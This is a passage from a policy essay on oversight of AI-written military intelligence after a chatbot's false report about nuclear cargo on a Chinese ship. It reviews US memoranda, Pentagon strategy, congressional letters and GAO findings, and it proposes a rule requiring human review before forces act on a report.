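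As safeguards, the new memorandum requires that AI systems be reliable, robust and controllable, and that agencies test them. Officials had 90 days, until early September, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, and 120 days to submit standard testing methods. It is unclear from public documents whether they met either deadline, and some of this material may be classified.

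However, the memorandum does not require anyone to review an AI-written report. It mentions human oversight only once, to criticise foreign competitors for neglecting it. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable, but in a sentence about free speech, bias, surveillance and privacy, not the accuracy of intelligence.

Commentators disagree about how much the memorandum changes. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from governance first to speed first. EPIC, a privacy group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). But Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), sees the memorandum as part of a more cautious turn after the administration's first year. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and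 Leaves Unresolved*, a joint commentary with Nguyen, Michael Horowitz finds more continuity than change. Horowitz, who ran the aircraft identification experiments and used to work at the Pentagon, likes the emphasis on human accountability but doubts that people will trust this White House to apply it.

Accountability may well make a commander more careful about boarding a ship, but it works mainly through what happens after a mistake. A commander who doesn't know that a chatbot identified the cargo has no particular reason to ask how it was identified before boarding.

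Other recent rules address related problems. A notice from ISOO (2026), the federal office that oversees the handling of classified information, covers the use of such information with AI tools, but an analyst could protect all of it and still circulate a false report. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to form a team to assess AI models, which is useful but applies to the software rather than the individual reports that people write with it.

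### The Pentagon's case for speed

Defense Secretary Hegseth argues for fast adoption in the AI strategy he signed on 9 January, published by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, because forces "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". The strategy's most quoted trade-off is probably that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

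In this view, delay is dangerous. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats obstacles to data sharing, testing and contracting as "operational risks". People could die if an attack goes unnoticed while officials spend months approving a better model that would have spotted it. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said AI had also greatly reduced the time it takes to write reports that Congress requires, Fortune (2026) reported. Congress required about 1,400 of these in 2020, up from 500 in 2000.

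The argument about old models is sound even if false triggers are the only concern. Newer models tend to invent less, so keeping an old one in use while a committee studies its successor could lead to more false reports. Testers could also rerun a fixed set of cases on a new model within days, which would fit Hegseth's 30-day target. Human reviewers adapt more slowly, and one who has learned that a model tends to confuse ships with similar names may have to learn a different set of mistakes a month later.

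The trade-off is harder to defend as a general rule because the two risks vary widely with the task. An AI that misfiles travel claims does little harm while its developers fix it, so the Pentagon has little reason to delay using it. A false report about a nuclear cargo can lead a military to launch aircraft within hours. The strategy covers both kinds of work but does not set a stricter standard for intelligence work. It also directs officials to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but not how many false reports it produces.

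The strategy creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where barriers may need to be removed. The board could also waive a rule requiring human review if that rule existed only in Pentagon policy.

The department has also reduced its capacity for independent testing. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational tests of weapons and other systems to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He expected the cut to save $300 million a year. Staffing has since partly recovered.

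Meanwhile, more AI has been reaching the networks where people write intelligence reports. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the companies whose technology the Pentagon plans to put on classified networks. One stated purpose is to "streamline data synthesis", which is roughly what the chatbot did when it combined public and secret information about the ship.

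### The senators' letter

On 21 September, three days after the ship story broke, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for investigations. They are the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence committee, its armed services committee and its defence spending subcommittee. They wrote to ask Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to give inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to the facts.

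The letter, quoted at length by IANS, covers the ship report and the strike on the school in Minab. The senators also want to know whether there have been other undisclosed serious failures of AI-assisted targeting, and they want the findings made public as far as possible. In their view, agencies have put faster adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance. They blame the revocation of Memorandum 25 and a Pentagon strategy that treats governance as an obstacle.

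The dates only partly support them. The strategy came before both incidents and could have contributed to them. But Trump did not revoke Memorandum 25 until June, after the Minab strike on 28 February and after the ship report circulated during the war in the spring. The framework's rule on AI-written intelligence was therefore almost certainly still in force when the analyst sent the ship report. Either the analyst broke the rule, or it did not apply because the analyst had contributed something to the report, or people had stopped paying attention to it. Restoring the same text would not fix any of these problems.

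The senators also ask for too much when they write that tradecraft standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard has kept all human errors out of intelligence reports. An agency that took this literally would have to stop using AI or stop issuing reports, and either could cause it to miss an attack. A more realistic aim is to catch the errors that might lead to military action.

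There is no public sign yet that the inspectors general have reported on either incident. The DoD Inspector General (2026) lists a classified joint evaluation of how NGA integrated Maven, but it is dated 10 February, 18 days before the Minab strike, so it can't have examined what went wrong there.

In late October, the senior minority members of two House committees requested a closed briefing on AI in military operations. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that they asked about document retention, among other subjects. If nobody saved the analyst's question and the chatbot's answer, investigators may never learn whether the question was leading.

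### Three of ten posts filled

The Pentagon calls its effort to make AI safe and trustworthy *Responsible AI*. On 14 October, GAO reported on the effort's progress. At the time, the department counted 378 uses of AI.

The office in charge had permission to hire ten people for this work, including an ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, as *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were incomplete in April. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Four parts of the department told GAO that during this gap they had run into problems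 the council could have helped with.

These figures show neglect, but even with ten people, each overseeing about 38 uses of AI, the office would not have checked individual intelligence reports. It writes guidance and provides tools for others. The Pentagon has agreed to GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing problem. Both are sensible, but neither would have led to a second person reading the ship report.

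The Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The Air Force complained that it could not learn enough about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. So the people who handle intercepts may have powerful models on their networks without the tools intended to help them use those models safely.

GAO also surveyed ten organisations, including NGA and Special Operations Command, which employed the analyst in the ship case. Nine had set up oversight bodies or taken steps to do so, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. Each described only one use of AI, and GAO warned that the answers don't represent the whole department.

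### Human control of launch, but not of the information

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is probably the best-known international commitment on military AI. It is not binding, and it does not cover the information people use to make that decision. If a president ordered retaliation because an AI system falsely reported a missile launch, the order would still comply with the agreement because a human made the decision.

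Some other texts go further by including the word "informing". Shanahan traces how this wording came and went.

| Text | What people should control |
|---|---|
| Paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for the UN, 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| First draft of an American declaration on military AI | The same |
| Published version of that declaration | Nuclear weapons not mentioned |
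| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

The 2022 paper does not mention AI, but its word "informing" would cover an AI-written warning. The framework that Trump revoked used similar wording for decisions by an American president. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which is still in force, makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Like the agreement with Xi, this policy covers the last step but not the information that leads to it.

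Governments may have practical reasons to avoid the word "informing" in these rules, since it could require a person to approve each satellite reading before a missile warning goes out. Human "involvement" is also vague and could include an officer who approves a summary without opening the intercept it is based on. But governments could require human review of written assessments without requiring it for sensor readings.

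Commitments by other countries have the same gap. NATO's principles for military AI include accountability and traceability, and British defence policy sets rules for making AI systems dependable, but these are general requirements for systems and don't include instructions for checking a particular report. China's 2021 position paper on military AI calls for human control of weapons. The UN General Assembly resolution that Russia voted against in 2023 was also about weapons, specifically autonomous ones.

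The United States and China could perhaps make a narrower agreement, in which each promises that a named officer will read the original evidence before its forces board the other's ships. Neither could verify that the other was keeping the promise, but that is also true of the 2024 agreement. In a dispute like the one over the *Yinhe*, an officer who had read the evidence could at least answer questions about it.

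### What a workable rule would require

A review rule has to be short enough for a tired watch officer to follow. It might read like this:

> A qualified person who did not write the intelligence must check every claim on which an action depends before our forces board, strike or move to confront the ships, aircraft or territory of a country we are not already fighting. The reviewer must see the original intercept, image or document and, if AI helped to produce the claim, the question given to the model and its answer. The reviewer must record what they opened, and whether a source states the claim, someone inferred it, or nothing supports it. The reviewer can hold the action. Only the commander of the operation can override a hold, and must give reasons in writing. If waiting would lose the chance to act, the commander may take reversible steps at once. Forces under attack may defend themselves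 without a review.

This rule applies when someone plans an action, not when an analyst releases a report. An analyst often can't tell which of 5,000 reports will lead a commander to send planes, but the commander knows. The other reports can still go out quickly with the usual labels and citations.

The rule also covers reports that people wrote without AI, because a rule that covered only AI-written reports would give hurried analysts a reason to hide their use of a chatbot. The wider rule would also have applied in August 1964, when someone could have compared the translation about "two ships" with the two original messages.

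A commander can identify which claims need checking by asking, for each one, whether the operation would still make sense without it. There was no reason to board the Chinese ship without the nuclear components, so that claim needs checking, but the ship's tonnage probably doesn't.

The checking itself should not take many hours. If a headquarters plans 20 such operations a week, each depending on three claims that take 20 minutes to check, the work comes to 20 hours a week. Keeping a reviewer available at all hours takes more staff time, because one post staffed around the clock needs at least five people. They will not be experts in everything, so the person on duty needs a list of specialists to call, for example on nuclear procurement or a regional dialect.

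The reviewer's power to hold an action is likely to meet the most resistance, because it lets a fairly junior person stop a commander's operation. As a compromise, a commander who has other reasons to believe a report can override the hold, but must write those reasons down. This takes a few minutes and leaves a record for inspectors. If commanders override nearly every hold, either the reviewers are too cautious or the commanders aren't listening, and someone can review the cases to find out which.

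The emergency exception is the easiest part to abuse, because almost anything can look urgent in a crisis. Directive 206's 30-day exception for missing sources would be far too generous here. Under the draft rule, a commander may launch planes or move a frigate nearer in an emergency, but may not board a ship. Even reversible steps can alarm the other side, so commanders would still need to choose inconspicuous ones where they can. An inspector general could review every use of the exception afterwards and count how often the situation was actually urgent.

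The draft rule would not apply to wars already under way. American forces struck about 340 targets a day in Iran, and reviewing each one for an hour would have required more than 40 people working eight-hour shifts every day. That might be justified after Minab, but targeting has its own procedures, and the simplest way to improve them would be to make vetting compulsory. The rule would also be useless for missile warning, where leaders may have only minutes to decide.

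Congress would probably have to put the basic duty into law, because the Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in law. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues more broadly that the defence and intelligence bills should include the June memorandum's main safeguards and money for independent evaluation, to make these commitments last. Laws change more slowly than AI, so Congress could set out who must check what before an action and leave the forms and software to the agencies.

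### The Chinese ship under this rule

If the rule had been in force in the spring of 2026, commanders would have started planning to intercept the ship when the analyst's report arrived. They would have identified the claim that mattered, that the ship was carrying nuclear cargo, and called the reviewer. Planes could have taken off in the meantime, because they could turn back.

The reviewer asks for the manifest, the intercepts and the analyst's exchange with the chatbot. If the chatbot misreported the manifest and it actually lists rice, the reviewer puts the boarding on hold within minutes. If the chatbot relied on an intercept about another ship with a similar name, comparing the registration numbers should reveal the mistake, provided that the intercept includes one.

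Vacuum pumps would be harder to judge because they also have innocent uses. The reviewer would telephone a procurement specialist, then record that the nuclear use is inferred and that no source states it. The commander could still reasonably decide to board, given the harm a real nuclear cargo might do. But the commander would now see the nuclear use as a guess rather than an established fact, and might first ask for a closer look at the customer.

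The rule could still fail if the analyst had not saved the exchange, or if a reviewer short of time asked the same chatbot whether the report was right. Commanders might declare an emergency because the ship was approaching port, but they would still have to wait for the review before boarding it.

In the real case, officials caught the mistake without this rule, so the rule might mainly have started the check a few hours earlier, whether or not anyone on duty had doubts.
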